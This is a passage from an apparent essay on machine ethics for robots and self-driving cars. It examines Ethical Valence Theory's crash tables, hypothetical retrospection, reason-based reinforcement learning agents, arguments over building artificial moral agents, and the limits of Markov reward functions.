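In normal traffic, the car follows an ordinary Markov decision process that rewards progress and efficiency. It has three duties: not to endanger its passengers, not to endanger other road users, and to obey traffic regulations. The car deliberates ethically only if every available action would breach at least one of these duties. If it can avoid hurting someone only by breaking a traffic rule, it should break the rule.

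The restriction keeps ethics out of routine decisions, but because "harm" here means injury from a collision, it also excludes most of what people dislike about robots. The robot at the lift could always wait, and asking someone to leave injures nobody, so the wheelchair user's objection would never trigger deliberation.

Once the car is deliberating, it must identify which risks are severe. Evans and colleagues take severity thresholds from research on past accidents. These thresholds are based on the difference in velocity between the two parties just before impact. For vehicles, the threshold is typically the difference at which the chance of a serious injury reaches 10 per cent.

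| Collision | Threshold (m/s) | Threshold (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 6.94 | 25 |
| Vehicle, frontal | 7.78 | 28 |
| Vehicle, from the rear | 10.56 | 38 |
| Vehicle, driver's side | 5.56 | 20 |
| Vehicle, passenger's side | 6.39 | 23 |

To compare actions, the car estimates harm as the change in a person's velocity during the crash, multiplied by a vulnerability factor of 1 / (1 − p), where p is the probability of serious injury. It then averages this harm over the possible outcomes, since steering does not always work as intended. In the simulation, an action succeeds with probability 0.8 and produces each of the two neighbouring actions with probability 0.1. The sharpest turns have only one neighbour, so they succeed with probability 0.9.

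### A pedestrian, an oncoming car and a wall

The simulated car carries one young person and two adults. It can swerve left into an oncoming Citroën carrying a young person and an old one, go straight on and hit a young pedestrian, or swerve right into a wall. The pedestrian ranks first, the people in the Citroën second and the car's own passengers third. The table gives the published expected harms at two speeds. A total has been added for comparison.

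| Speed and action | Own passengers | Citroën | Pedestrian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 km/h: hit the Citroën | 7.02 | 15.12 | 1.57 | 23.71 |
| 54 km/h: hit the pedestrian | 2.46 | 1.68 | 12.57 | 16.71 |
| 54 km/h: hit the wall | 12.64 | 0 | 1.57 | 14.21 |
| 27 km/h: hit the Citroën | 4.08 | 9.76 | 0.56 | 14.40 |
| 27 km/h: hit the pedestrian | 1.12 | 1.08 | 4.51 | 6.71 |
| 27 km/h: hit the wall | 4.86 | 0 | 0.56 | 5.42 |

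At 54 km/h, all three collisions exceed their thresholds. The altruist may sacrifice its passengers' safety only if the risk to them is not severe, so it minimises harm to them and runs over the pedestrian. The egoist may protect its passengers only if nobody ranked above them is at severe risk, so it hits the wall. At 27 km/h, hitting the pedestrian and hitting the wall are both below the thresholds, so the altruist hits the wall and the egoist hits the pedestrian.

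It is strange that the car called an altruist is the one that runs over a young pedestrian at the more dangerous speed. The switch is also abrupt, since the altruist chooses the wall if it would hit it at 7.7 m/s, but chooses the pedestrian if it would hit the wall at 7.9 m/s. The faster the car goes, the more the pedestrian has to give up for people who chose to ride in it. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that switching from protecting one party to protecting the other may look extreme, and that endless compromises between the two are possible.

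A car that minimised the total would hit the wall at both speeds, which many people would prefer. But the published figures treat each vehicle as one party. Counting the three passengers and the two people in the Citroën individually raises the total at 54 km/h to 39.49 for the wall and only 23.31 for the pedestrian, so the same car would now run the pedestrian over, as it would at 27 km/h. This is good evidence for the pluralist complaint, because the verdict depends on a choice about how to count people that nobody could detect from the total.

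The harm figures are rough, as Evans and colleagues admit. They appear to use a success rate of 0.8 for the passengers and 0.9 for the Citroën in the same swerve, although correcting this changes none of the choices. A larger problem is that the vulnerability factor at 54 km/h is about 1.11 for both the pedestrian and passengers hitting the wall. That corresponds to a 10 per cent chance of serious injury, which is the chance at a threshold speed, but this car is going about twice that fast. It also makes a pedestrian no more vulnerable than a passenger. The two profiles still work despite this error because they never compare one party's harm with another's, but a method that added the harms together would not.

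### Which traits may count

Evans and colleagues do not fix a list of traits for valences. They mention age, health, income and occupation among the possibilities, and recognise that most choices will be controversial. Germany's ethics commission on automated and connected driving, which they quote, forbids "any distinction based on personal features", including age, gender and physical or mental constitution. Their sample ranking would therefore be unacceptable in Germany. They suggest that categories of road user, such as cyclist and pedestrian, might satisfy the commission.

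Removing age from the ranking in the simulation leaves the pedestrian first, but the Citroën no longer ranks above the robot car. It ties, or ranks lower because it carries fewer people. At 54 km/h, the egoist now only has to avoid severe risk to the pedestrian, and swerving into the Citroën does that with less expected harm to its own passengers (7.02) than hitting the wall (12.64). On the most natural reading of the profile, then, a rule against discrimination would send the car into oncoming traffic. This suggests that the age ranking was making up for a defect in the profile, which protects people only if they outrank the passengers, though it doesn't show that people should be ranked by age.

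The German rule may also exclude distinctions that seem fair. Read strictly, it would prevent a car from giving a wheelchair user extra protection because of a disability. A category based on how someone is travelling, such as "person using a mobility aid", might avoid this problem. However, age and disability can affect how badly a collision would injure someone, and so how strong that person's claim is. If a car may not use such facts at all, its estimates of harm will be less accurate for the people most likely to be hurt.

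The transport researcher Noah Goodall raised a related problem. Suppose a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, and only one is wearing a helmet. Hitting the one with the helmet probably causes less injury, but it makes careful riders the preferred targets and gives others a reason not to wear one. Hitting the one without the helmet removes that incentive, but would seem to punish that rider for breaking the law.

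The incentive is probably weak, because a helmet protects its wearer in every kind of crash and very few crashes would involve this choice. But the unfairness does not depend on how often the case arises. Evans and colleagues suggest that it might be wise to leave helmets out, or to let public opinion settle how much they matter. Leaving helmets out of the valences would not be enough to treat the riders equally, because a helmet also reduces the likely injury and so weakens the wearer's claim. The car's calculation would also have to leave out some of the available information about how badly each rider would be hurt.

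### Acceptable enough and moral enough

Evans and colleagues want a policy that is acceptable enough for people to trust and moral enough not to copy the worst human inclinations. They worry that a car that followed a strict moral theory might strike people as what the philosopher Derek Leben calls a "morally superior robot villain", and that a car that followed popular opinion might reproduce popular prejudices.

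The theory uses valences to bring public attitudes into the car's decision, but nothing in the method limits which attitudes may enter. If a survey found that people would rather spare the rich, the car could rank road users by income unless a rule from outside the theory, like the German one, prevented it. Evans and colleagues leave open what designers should do if following the data would threaten people's civil or human rights.

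Evans, de Moura and colleagues return to this worry in a later chapter, *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023). They deny that a valence measures popularity and say that it should reflect factors such as vulnerability, fairness and liability. That would be an improvement, but vulnerability already affects a person's moral claim. The chapter also still lists age and gender as possible criteria, and a ranking by age doesn't reflect who caused a crash.

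The chapter also extends valences to everyday driving by making them weights in the car's reward function. The penalty for coming too close to a road user is multiplied by that person's valence, so a stronger valence makes the car slow down or keep farther away. This addresses the complaint that the original theory applied only to crashes, but it also combines the claims into a single total again. If passing close to a cyclist carries a penalty of 2 and the cyclist's weight is 3, the car will still pass close when that gains it more than 6 in reward for progress.

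### Judging a plan by several theories

Ethical Valence Theory keeps people's claims separate, but all its claims concern physical harm. Moral theories also disagree about what matters. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) imagine Jane, who wants to give away her fortune. Under one theory, she should fund deworming pills for distant children. Under another, she should support local soup kitchens. She cannot work out which theory is right.

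Kolker and colleagues address this kind of doubt with the Multi-Moral Markov Decision Process. It has the usual states, actions and transition probabilities, but a set of moral theories replaces the reward function. Each theory has its own kind of information and its own way of handling risk. A utilitarian theory may use numbers and average them, while an absolute ban on stealing depends only on whether a plan has any chance of involving theft. People with a stake in the robot, such as owners, regulators and those it affects, can rank some theories above others or leave them equal.

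To choose between plans, the robot uses hypothetical retrospection, a procedure devised by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. It imagines looking back from each possible outcome and asks whether the decision was wrong given what it knew at the time. In an earlier paper, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, follow Hansson in avoiding the word "regret", because people often regret things they could not have foreseen. They count an outcome against a plan only if, according to some theory, both of these are true:

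- Another plan could have led to a better outcome.
- That other plan already looked better when the robot made its choice.

In the smallest example, a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug with a 50 per cent chance of saving lives. If the company makes the beauty product, it can justifiably regret missing the chance to save lives, because research was the better bet. If it does the research and fails, it ends up with nothing, which is worse than a beauty product, but it has no justified regret because the beauty product never looked like the better choice. A plan's "non-acceptability" is the probability that it ends in justified regret. Here it is 1 for the beauty product and 0 for the research, so the company should do the research.

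Maximising expected utility gives the same answer, as it always does when the only theory is utilitarian. Nobody can then criticise the plan with the highest expected utility, because no other plan looked better beforehand. Every plan with a lower expected utility has at least one outcome open to criticism. The procedure can therefore change the choice only when the robot also uses another kind of theory, although Kolker and colleagues present it as an alternative to maximising expected utility.

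They illustrate this with Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His next delivery is two hours away. If he waits, he has a 60 per cent chance of dying in each hour, so his overall chance of dying is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84. He could instead steal insulin from his neighbour Carla. Both then survive with probability 0.6, only Hal or only Carla dies with probability 0.15 each, and both die with probability 0.1. If each death scores −10, waiting has an expected score of −8.4 and stealing −5.

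Hal's plans are judged by two equally ranked theories, utilitarianism and an absolute ban on stealing. Waiting is open to utilitarian criticism whenever Hal dies, so its non-acceptability is 0.84. Stealing breaks the ban however it turns out, so its non-acceptability is 1. Hal should therefore wait, even though he will probably die.

Equal ranking therefore favours the ban. Stealing would score 1 even if it were certain to save Hal and could not hurt Carla, and waiting can never score more than 1 when only the utilitarian theory objects to it. Stealing could at best tie, if Hal were certain to die by waiting. The procedure makes the disagreement easy to see, but the stakeholders' ranking settles it. If they rank the utilitarian theory first, that theory blocks the ban's criticism and Hal steals.

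The paper's formula also does not match its published example. The example adds up the probabilities of the outcomes open to criticism, but the formula first multiplies each probability by the number of criticisms of that outcome. Waiting has three possible endings, and under the ban each one provides a criticism of every theft, so the formula gives stealing a score of 3 instead of 1. A plan could therefore look worse just because someone described the alternative in more detail.

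Hypothetical retrospection always identifies the plan least open to criticism, whereas strict constraints can leave a robot with no permitted policy. But that plan may not be a good compromise. Kolker and colleagues acknowledge in the earlier paper that combining incompatible theories can produce a "worst of both worlds" result.

A robot with a job to do also needs a limit on how much it gives up for morality. The 2025 paper gives the example of an investment system that keeps donating to charity until its owner is bankrupt. To prevent this, Kolker and colleagues set a budget and discard any plan expected to exceed it before using the moral theories to evaluate the rest. At the lift, a budget of 5 minutes would rule out waiting 8 minutes for the next one, so the robot would turn the wheelchair user out, just as it would with a fixed penalty of 5.

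### Counting values instead of applying theories

*Ethical Markov Decision Processes with Moral Worth as Rewards* (Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler design that does not need full moral theories. It uses a list of values, such as prudence, honesty and greed, each marked as positive, negative or neutral for the robot. Every step of a plan promotes each value, demotes it or has no effect on it. The robot keeps four separate counts: good caused, good undone, harm caused and harm repaired.

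The robot first finds the plans that do the least harm, then picks whichever of those does the most good. Repairing harm earns slightly less than full credit, so the robot has no reason to cause harm in order to repair it. Stojanovski and colleagues compare three plans, shown here with repairs earning 90 per cent credit.

| Plan | Good caused | Harm caused | Harm repaired | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
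| Blue | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Green | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Red | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Blue ranks first, and red ranks last even though it does the most good. Counting repairs separately handles a case that a simple test of whether policies are moral or immoral could not. A robot that makes someone get out of a lift and then calls another for them would score 0.1 for harm, compared with 1 for a robot that leaves without calling another and 0 for a robot that waits.

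But each value counts equally, and each step can promote or demote a value only by 1, so a white lie and a ruinous fraud would both add 1 to the count for dishonesty. The strict order also means a robot would refuse to do one small harm even to achieve an enormous good. Kolker and colleagues' theories can represent these differences because they allow numbers of any size, but someone has to supply the numbers.

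### The choice of combining rule

Pluralists concede that someone has to choose which claims or theories count, how they rank and how to combine them. The combining rule alone can make a large difference. In *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles*, de Moura, Chatila and colleagues (2020) tested three combining rules, none of which used valences. Their simulated car could not avoid a collision after two pedestrians stepped into the road and another vehicle approached.

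The contractarian rule, inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, selects the action that spreads expected harm most evenly, then reduces the largest harm if this doesn't increase anyone else's. The utilitarian rule minimises the total harm. The egalitarian rule also minimises a sum, but gives more weight to harms that vary widely. All three rules led the car to hit a pedestrian, but at different speeds. The table gives the expected harms of the chosen actions. The last column is the standard deviation, which is lower when the harm is spread more evenly.

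| Rule | Own car | First pedestrian | Second pedestrian | Other vehicle | Total | Unevenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractarian | 0.38 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 0.73 | 9.49 | 1.83 |
| Utilitarian | 0.36 | 3.90 | 0 | 0.69 | 4.96 | 1.56 |
| Egalitarian | 0.43 | 4.91 | 4.60 | 0.82 | 10.77 | 2.07 |

Of the three choices, the utilitarian one was the best for everyone and the most even, while the egalitarian one was the worst for everyone and the least even. The likely explanation is that each rule scores a first move by the collision predicted to follow under that rule. Braking while steering hard to one side, for example, had an expected harm to the other vehicle of 6.94 under the contractarian rule but only 0.69 under the utilitarian rule. The result does not show that utilitarians are right about fairness, but a designer who picked the contractarian or egalitarian rule because it sounded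 fairer would have got a less fair result, and would have learned this only by running the simulation.

A pluralist can still argue that keeping claims separate makes such mistakes easier to find. A regulator can read that a car protects the pedestrian unless its passengers are at severe risk, and can object to that, but would find much less to object to in a penalty of 4 in a reward function. In the 2023 chapter, Evans and colleagues write that putting a moral approach into an algorithm is less of a problem than selecting it and justifying it to society. They leave both tasks to the people who design, build and deploy the car, and do not claim that the car itself weighs anything morally.

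## The case that acceptability depends on reasons and accountability

Suppose a robot waits for the next lift, and the person in the wheelchair asks why. The robot could truthfully answer that waiting scored 7 and asking the person to leave scored 6, but that wouldn't explain why displacing someone should carry a penalty of 4. Some philosophers and roboticists think the missing explanation matters more than the score. They argue that people judge a robot partly by why it acted and whether anyone can answer for the act, and that an objective provides neither reasons nor accountability, however carefully the designer chose its numbers.

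### Intentions, reasons, norms and counterfactuals

Arnold and colleagues warned that a robot could learn shoplifting from shoplifters. They also argue that good examples would not be enough, because a robot that watched only well-behaved people might learn "what to do, but not why to do it". Their example is someone turning the valve on a fire hydrant.

To judge this person, an observer needs to know their intention, which distinguishes what they were trying to do from side effects on the street, the children playing nearby and the water supply. The observer also needs to know their reasons, which may be as narrow as getting water out of the hydrant or as broad as saving a house. Norms matter too, and they can conflict. For example, people need water to fight a fire, but its use may be restricted during a drought. Some norms work like taboos, which people only have to avoid breaking. Others,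 such as kindness to children, are aspirations that people can fulfil to different degrees. The observer also needs counterfactuals, such as what else the person could have done and whether they would have opened the hydrant if nothing had been burning.

Behaviour alone is a poor guide to which norm someone is following. For example, one helper who calls a nurse for someone in pain and another who rushes over to hold the person's hand are following the same norm. Arnold and colleagues add that a robot needs access to its reasons while it is still acting, so that it can recognise a mistake and correct it before the damage grows.

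Their target is inverse reinforcement learning, and even against that method some parts of their argument are stronger than others. They object that the method provides no values or utilities that anyone could look up and change. But the method infers a reward function, and if that function puts weights on named features, such as displacing someone, an engineer can read and alter them. A robot that plans with a model can also answer many counterfactual questions by recalculating. With a penalty of 4, it can work out that it would have asked the person to leave if the next lift had been 5 minutes away. But it cannot get a reason for the 4 from the reward function. The designer may have one, and the robot could store it, but the optimisation would run the same way without it.

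### Two robots that wait

Imagine two delivery robots that each find a wheelchair user in the lift. The next lift is 3 minutes away, and both robots wait. One incurs a very large penalty for displacing people. The other earns reward only for speed and has learned that arguing with passengers takes about 4 minutes.

Neither robot has a mind, so neither respects anyone, but the reason each one acts still matters because it is evidence about what the robot will do next. When the next lift is 6 minutes away, the robot with the penalty still waits and the other starts arguing. Someone could have predicted this from knowing why each robot had waited before, but not from watching them alone.

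Suppose that passengers always argue for longer than any lift takes, so the two robots behave alike in every situation they meet. Their behaviour could still differ later if passengers grew used to robots and gave in sooner. If that could never happen, the wheelchair user seems to lose nothing by meeting the robot that cares only about speed. But the companies, whose staff do have minds, still differ. One can tell the user that it built its robot to leave people in peace, while the other can say only that turning them out would have been slow. If acceptable conduct has to be justifiable to the people it affects, this difference matters, but it lies in what the companies did, not in what the robots did.

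The philosopher James Moor drew a related distinction that does not depend on consciousness. As Formosa and Ryan explain in *Making Moral Machines*, a cash machine is an "implicit ethical agent" because engineers hard-coded it to pay out the right amount and it contains no representation of honesty. An "explicit ethical agent" represents ethical considerations and uses them to choose, so it can act "from ethics, not merely according to ethics". The robot with the displacement penalty falls somewhere between the two. The penalty represents something that matters morally, but nothing in the robot distinguishes it from a number that represents the price of electricity.

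### What people expect of a morally competent robot

The psychologist Bertram Malle and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz ask what ordinary people would want from a robot besides good decisions. In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, Malle and Scheutz (2015) list five elements of moral competence:

- a system of norms
- a vocabulary for thinking and talking about them
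- the ability to notice violations and judge who deserves blame
- the ability to make decisions that the norms guide
- the ability to communicate about all this, by criticising, justifying, excusing or apologising

Malle and Scheutz suggest that people will treat a robot as a moral agent if it seems to have the norms and at least one of the other four elements. It doesn't need free will in any deep sense, because most people seem to mean little more by the term than the ability to choose and to act on the choice without much hindrance. They accept weighing values and probabilities as a sign of reasoned choice. An objective could therefore handle much of a robot's decision-making, but it would contribute little to the robot's ability to judge others or explain itself.

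In one of their examples, Sharon takes a T-shirt out of a shop without paying, and about 75 per cent of people assume that she meant to. If they learn that she was homeless and needed a shirt, that reason makes the act look intentional. If they learn that she forgot to take it off before leaving the fitting room, it looks like an accident. ShopWorld would record the same event in both cases, a customer leaving with goods she had not paid for.

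People also expect someone who breaks a norm on purpose to give a reason that justifies it, but they expect someone who breaks one by accident to give a cause that excuses it and to say what they could have done to prevent it. Serve Robotics gave a cause when it said that a safety system had stopped its robot in Mark Chaney's path. But the company had designed the robot to stop like that, so Chaney could fairly ask for its reasons as well.

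Malle and Scheutz say that their framework describes what people expect and does not settle what "true" moral competence is. It is therefore a better guide to social acceptance than to moral acceptability. They also predict that if a robot's actions clearly reveal caring, the actions will matter more to people than the internal structure behind them. They are probably right about people, but this is a reason to worry, because the robot whose only objective is speed could have a speech module that says "After you, I'm in no hurry". Passengers might prefer it to a robot that explained itself accurately. In *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) warn that an explanation constructed afterwards may not reflect the reasoning that produced the act, so its accuracy needs a separate guarantee.

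### Trust among maximisers

Robots also have to get along with people who cannot inspect their software. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers, in *Why and How Should Robots Behave Ethically?*, argues that this requires trust, a willingness to be vulnerable to someone because one expects them to behave well. Designers learn from textbooks to build agents that maximise expected utility, and in practice they usually define utility as the agent's own reward. Kuipers points out that such agents can easily produce bad outcomes for everyone, including themselves.

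His main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is easy to apply to robots on a pavement. Two robots from rival companies meet where the pavement narrows. If both give way a little, each scores 3. If one pushes on while the other gives way, the pusher scores 5 and the other 0. If both push on, they jam and score 1 each. Pushing scores higher whatever the other robot does, since it gets 5 instead of 3 if the other gives way and 1 instead of 0 if the other pushes. Both therefore push and score 1, when they could have scored 3. People will also stop giving way to a robot that is known for exploiting anyone who does.

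Kuipers himself makes much of the reply. He accepts that a utility function could count everyone's welfare equally, and he mentions proposals for including trustworthiness in it. In the pavement example, consider a robot that adds the other party's score to its own. If the other party gives way, the robot gets 6 by giving way and 5 by pushing. If the other party pushes, it gets 5 by giving way and 2 by pushing back, so it gives way in either case. A robot that counts only its own score would do the same if pushing carried a penalty of more than 2. The problem is therefore selfish rewards, not maximising.

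However, a robot can be trustworthy without anyone having grounds to trust it. A penalty of 3 for pushing deters the robot only until an urgent delivery raises the payoff for exploiting the other robot from 5 to 10, and passers-by can see neither the penalty nor the payoff. A flat rule against pushing is easier for strangers to rely on. Kuipers makes this point about the original prisoner's dilemma, where forbidding the prisoners to testify against each other leaves an obvious best move. He also thinks a surgeon may not sacrifice a patient to save five others, because a good surgeon "keeps faith with the patient". Yet he believes the purpose of morality is to improve the welfare of society. He regards utilities, rules and the examples of virtuous people as practical tools for that purpose, each useful in some contexts, so he criticizes relying on utility alone but still accepts its use.

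### The care robot that leaves to recharge

Baum, Hermanns and Speith describe a hospital robot that looks after up to three patients in separate rooms. It can answer a request or recharge, and once it starts charging it continues until the battery is full. A request may be for a glass of water or for resuscitation. The robot isn't told which, because patients might otherwise always claim the highest priority, so it has to rely on probabilities. The designers can put patients ahead of the robot's own operation by making the reward for saving a life larger than the penalty for a flat battery.

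Rewarding the robot for saving lives produces the right act in simple cases, but not when one patient competes with others who may need help later. Suppose the robot is beside someone who needs resuscitation and has enough power to help, but not to return to the charging station afterwards. It gains 100 points for saving a life and loses 50 for running out of power, so staying is worth 50. Leaving is worth 100 for every life the robot expects to save once it has recharged, so it leaves if that number is above 0.5. Raising the value of a life to 1,000 raises the threshold to 0.95, but no value can raise it above 1, so the robot will always leave the patient if it expects to save two people later.

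Baum, Hermanns and Speith say that at least some ethicists would condemn this. They add that even an ethicist who approved of the calculation should not want such a robot, because nobody who saw it turn round and leave would trust it. They conclude that no assignment of utilities will do. This goes too far, because designers could add a large penalty for abandoning a patient who is in front of the robot, as the argument from consequentialising suggests. They partly anticipate this objection. They grant that adjusting utilities might be enough for a full moral agent that accepted consequentialism, since such an agent would take the loss of trust into account, but they answer that robots are not such agents, that consequentialism is not common sense, and that people want guarantees in advance.

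Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) argue in *Acting for the Right Reasons* that an agent trained by reward lacks "explicable justification" for its conduct even when the conduct is right, because it chooses the action it estimates will earn the most reward. If a penalty of 2,000 kept the robot at the bedside, the patient's family would learn the size of the penalty but not why leaving would have been wrong.

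Baum, Hermanns and Speith propose that the robot construct arguments instead. For every situation it might be in, and every moral principle that applies there, the robot forms an argument for the options the principle permits. The argument's strength is the probability of the situation multiplied by the importance of the principle. The robot adds up the strengths for each option, adds the option's expected utility, and picks the option with the highest total. An option with a moral strength of 18 and a utility of 3 (21 in total) therefore beats one with 10 of each (20 in total).

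The proposal was meant to go beyond maximising, but the robot still maximises a sum. The design also gives up the guarantees, since nobody could verify that the robot would attempt a rescue whenever there was hope. In return, the robot keeps a record of which considerations counted and by how much. Baum, Hermanns and Speith say this makes its behaviour always justifiable, but that is true only if the strengths assigned to the considerations are defensible. Still, the design shows that a robot can have both an objective and an account of its reasons.

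### Reasons as a filter

The 2024 design drops the sum and instead lets the agent choose only actions that its moral reasons allow. The agent still learns its task by reinforcement learning. It has to carry a package across a grid with land to the north and south, water between them and one narrow bridge. People wander about, sometimes fall in, and drown unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent moves onto a bridge square where someone is standing, it pushes that person into the water.

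The agent's moral knowledge is a "reason theory", based on work by the philosopher John Horty. Each rule links a fact to an obligation, such as "if someone is on the bridge, wait" and "if someone is drowning, rescue them". A ranking determines which rule prevails when the agent cannot obey both. At every step the agent does the following:

1. It identifies the morally relevant facts.
2. It finds the rules that apply and checks whether any single action would satisfy them all.
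3. If none would, it follows the higher-ranked rule, or picks one at random if it has no ranking.
4. It removes every action that would breach the resulting obligations, and its learned policy chooses from what is left.

Experts write SLEEC rules in advance, but this agent starts with no rules and learns them from correction. A "moral judge", either a person or a program, tells it what it should have done and why. If the agent ignores a drowning person, the judge says it should have attempted a rescue because someone was drowning, and the agent adds that rule. If the agent already had that rule but waited for someone on the bridge instead, it ranks rescuing above waiting from then on.

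People criticise each other in much the same way, and the judge never has to assign a number to a life. But a single correction sets the ranking for every later case with the same facts. The designers also have not settled how to handle inconsistent feedback. If one judge ranks rescuing above waiting and another does the reverse, each rule would outrank the other.

### A drowning person and a person on the bridge

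Dargasz (2025) built the agent for a master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. In this version, the learned policy ranks the actions, and the filter lets through the highest-ranked permissible one. Because rescue is a goal and not just a limit on what the agent may do, a separate policy takes over when the agent must rescue someone. The judge was a program that always put rescue first.

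Dargasz compared the agent with one trained by Rodríguez Soto's method, which calculates how much weight a moral reward needs. Each agent made 1,000 runs on a map of seven by seven squares.

| | Reason-based agent | Reward-trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a successful delivery | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs in which someone needed rescue | 631 | 874 |
| Runs with a successful rescue | 631 | 874 |
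| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The reward-trained agent met more emergencies because it had learned where a person would fall in and waited there. The reason-based agent often finished its delivery before anyone fell.

All 44 pushes happened when the two obligations conflicted. On this map, an agent had time to let the person on the bridge move on and still save the one in the water. The reward-trained agent learned to do this, even though it could not give a reason for its actions. The reason-based agent, which could, behaved worse because it rushed across and knocked people into the water, though it later rescued them.

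Dargasz replies that the judge did not know how long a person could stay afloat, so putting rescue first was sound, and that the reward-trained agent had exploited a peculiarity of one map. This is a fair warning about using a reward-trained agent on a real river. But the reason-based agent did not adapt when the risk of drowning changed. In a further test, every run began with the conflict, and a collision had an even chance of pushing the person into the water. When the drowning person had a 10 per cent chance of dying at each step, the agent rescued people in time in 761 of 1,000 runs and pushed someone into the water 456 times. When the chance was 30 per cent, it rescued people in time in only 413 runs and pushed someone into the water 450 times.

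The agent kept rushing because its reasons contain no probabilities or consequences. Dargasz sees this as an advantage, since a morally trivial change in the odds cannot suddenly reverse the agent's conduct, but also acknowledges it as a limitation. The limitation is serious by the standard of Arnold and colleagues, because somebody knocked into the river would want to know what would have happened if the agent had waited a moment, and the agent's moral reasoning did not include that.

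Separating reasons from skills worked better. When Dargasz changed where people fell in, the reason-based agent kept going to the old place and made 99 rescues in 396 runs with an emergency. Replacing only its rescue policy fixed this. The reward-trained agent made 61 rescues in 791 such runs, and needed a new weight and complete retraining. On a larger map with three bridges, the reason-based agent still performed well, but calculating the reward-trained agent's weight exceeded a two-hour limit.

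But the agent could still act wrongly when its reason was correct. In another test, Dargasz moved a stationary person from one bridge to the other. The agent pushed people off 438 times in 1,000 runs, because the network that predicts collisions had never learned about anyone standing there. The agent's rule still forbade pushing, so a record of its reasons would have shown no fault.

Dargasz also accepts that the agent's acts are justifiable only if the judge taught it sound reasons. Dargasz warns against relying on public opinion alone to choose those reasons, and suggests involving ethicists and starting the agent with reasons that many moral theories support.

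### Whether robots should make moral decisions at all

If a person has to answer for a decision, perhaps a person should make it. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) examine the arguments for building robots that reason about moral questions beyond safety without real-time human input. They find every argument inadequate and hold that commercial development should stop until someone produces a better one, which puts the burden of proof on the builders. They also cite Johnson and Miller, who want responsibility to stay "tethered to humans", and the robot ethicist Amanda Sharkey, who objects to the word "ethical" and calls for "safe" machines instead.

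Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that a machine can work in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. They are answering supporters of moral machines, who say such machines are inevitable because robots are entering hospitals, care homes and armies. Corti, for example, is software that analyses emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, but the human operator decides what to do. Similarly, a therapy dog in a care home needs training, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics.

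Supporters also argue that moral reasoning would stop robots from hurting people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that engineers already prevent harm by other means, such as guards on lawnmowers and sensors on lift doors. Some supporters add that complex robots will face situations their designers could not foresee. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins propose restricting where such robots operate. AlphaGo's designers may not know its next move, but this is harmless because it only plays Go. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also worry that calling a machine "moral" invites people to believe that it cares about them.

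Formosa and Ryan wrote their paper largely as a reply, and conclude that there are strong reasons to develop artificial moral agents responsibly. They would replace blanket arguments with questions about which agents suit which contexts and purposes. They say that nobody disputes that robots should be safe, and that demanding safety therefore amounts to allowing only implicit ethical agents such as the cash machine. Critics object that people disagree about ethics. Formosa and Ryan answer that people also agree about a great deal, and that war and medicine already have widely supported principles. Critics also doubt that anyone can put ethics into code. Formosa and Ryan answer that programs mastered Go even though people struggled to write down what an expert player knows. The comparison is weaker than they suggest, because a game of Go ends with a winner, whereas no final score shows whether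 a robot has treated someone acceptably.

Formosa and Ryan's example of an explicit ethical agent is a self-driving car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and, if a crash is inevitable, swerves towards the smaller number to maximise happiness. They believe engineers could probably build a very simple version now, but leave open whether anyone should. Part of the dispute seems to be about labels. The car's designers have already decided that the number of pedestrians should determine where it swerves, and the car only counts them. Formosa and Ryan call this an explicit ethical judgement by the car, but one could equally call it a human decision that the car carries out later.

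At the lift, a fixed rule that the robot always waits would probably be enough, and would keep the decision with its designers. Referring each case to a person also works when there is time, as there is for Corti's operators. It would have helped little in Chaney's case, where the robot had only moments to react. Restricting where robots go would have helped him, but that decision belongs to the company and the city. The robot would contribute to accountability by accurately recording why it stopped, so that someone at the company could explain the stop and, if possible, defend it.

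## What reward functions can and cannot express

A robot may choose its actions by maximising reward, but the usual kind of reward function cannot fit every standard of conduct, contrary to what defenders of a single reward function assume. A simple example with two patients proves this.

### Treating two patients alike

A care robot visits two patients in turn and can make each visit long (A) or short (B). Either length is fine, but the robot must treat both patients alike, so the plans "A, A" and "B, B" are acceptable and "A, B" and "B, A" are not. Suppose the reward function is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state (which patient the robot is with) and action (how long it stays).

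The plans "A, A" and "A, B" both begin with a long visit and earn the same reward at the first patient, so "A, A" ranks higher only if a long visit earns more than a short one at the second patient. By the same reasoning, "B, B" ranks above "B, A" only if a short visit earns more at the second patient. These conditions contradict each other, so no Markov reward function ranks the acceptable plans above the unacceptable ones. Discounting doesn't help, because it shrinks both rewards at the second patient by the same factor.

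The designer can fix this by adding to the state at the second patient a record of how the robot treated the first. The reward can then be 1 if the second visit matches the first and 0 if it doesn't, so both acceptable plans score 1 and the others score 0.

A designer who would settle for one acceptable plan doesn't need the repair. A reward of 1 for every long visit makes "A, A" the best plan, with a score of 2. The unequal plans score 1 and "B, B" scores 0, so a robot without time for two long visits would make one long and one short. Some people would defend that choice, since the second patient gains nothing if the robot also cuts the first visit short. But if equal treatment is a requirement, this reward function fails as soon as the robot falls short of the best plan.

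### Sets of acceptable policies

The two patients are a small instance of a theorem by Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. (Abel had earlier co-written the paper that discusses Cake or Death.) They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learner, Bob, through rewards alone. The task can take three forms:

- a set of acceptable policies, with every other policy unacceptable
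- a ranking of policies, which may leave some of them unranked
- a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length

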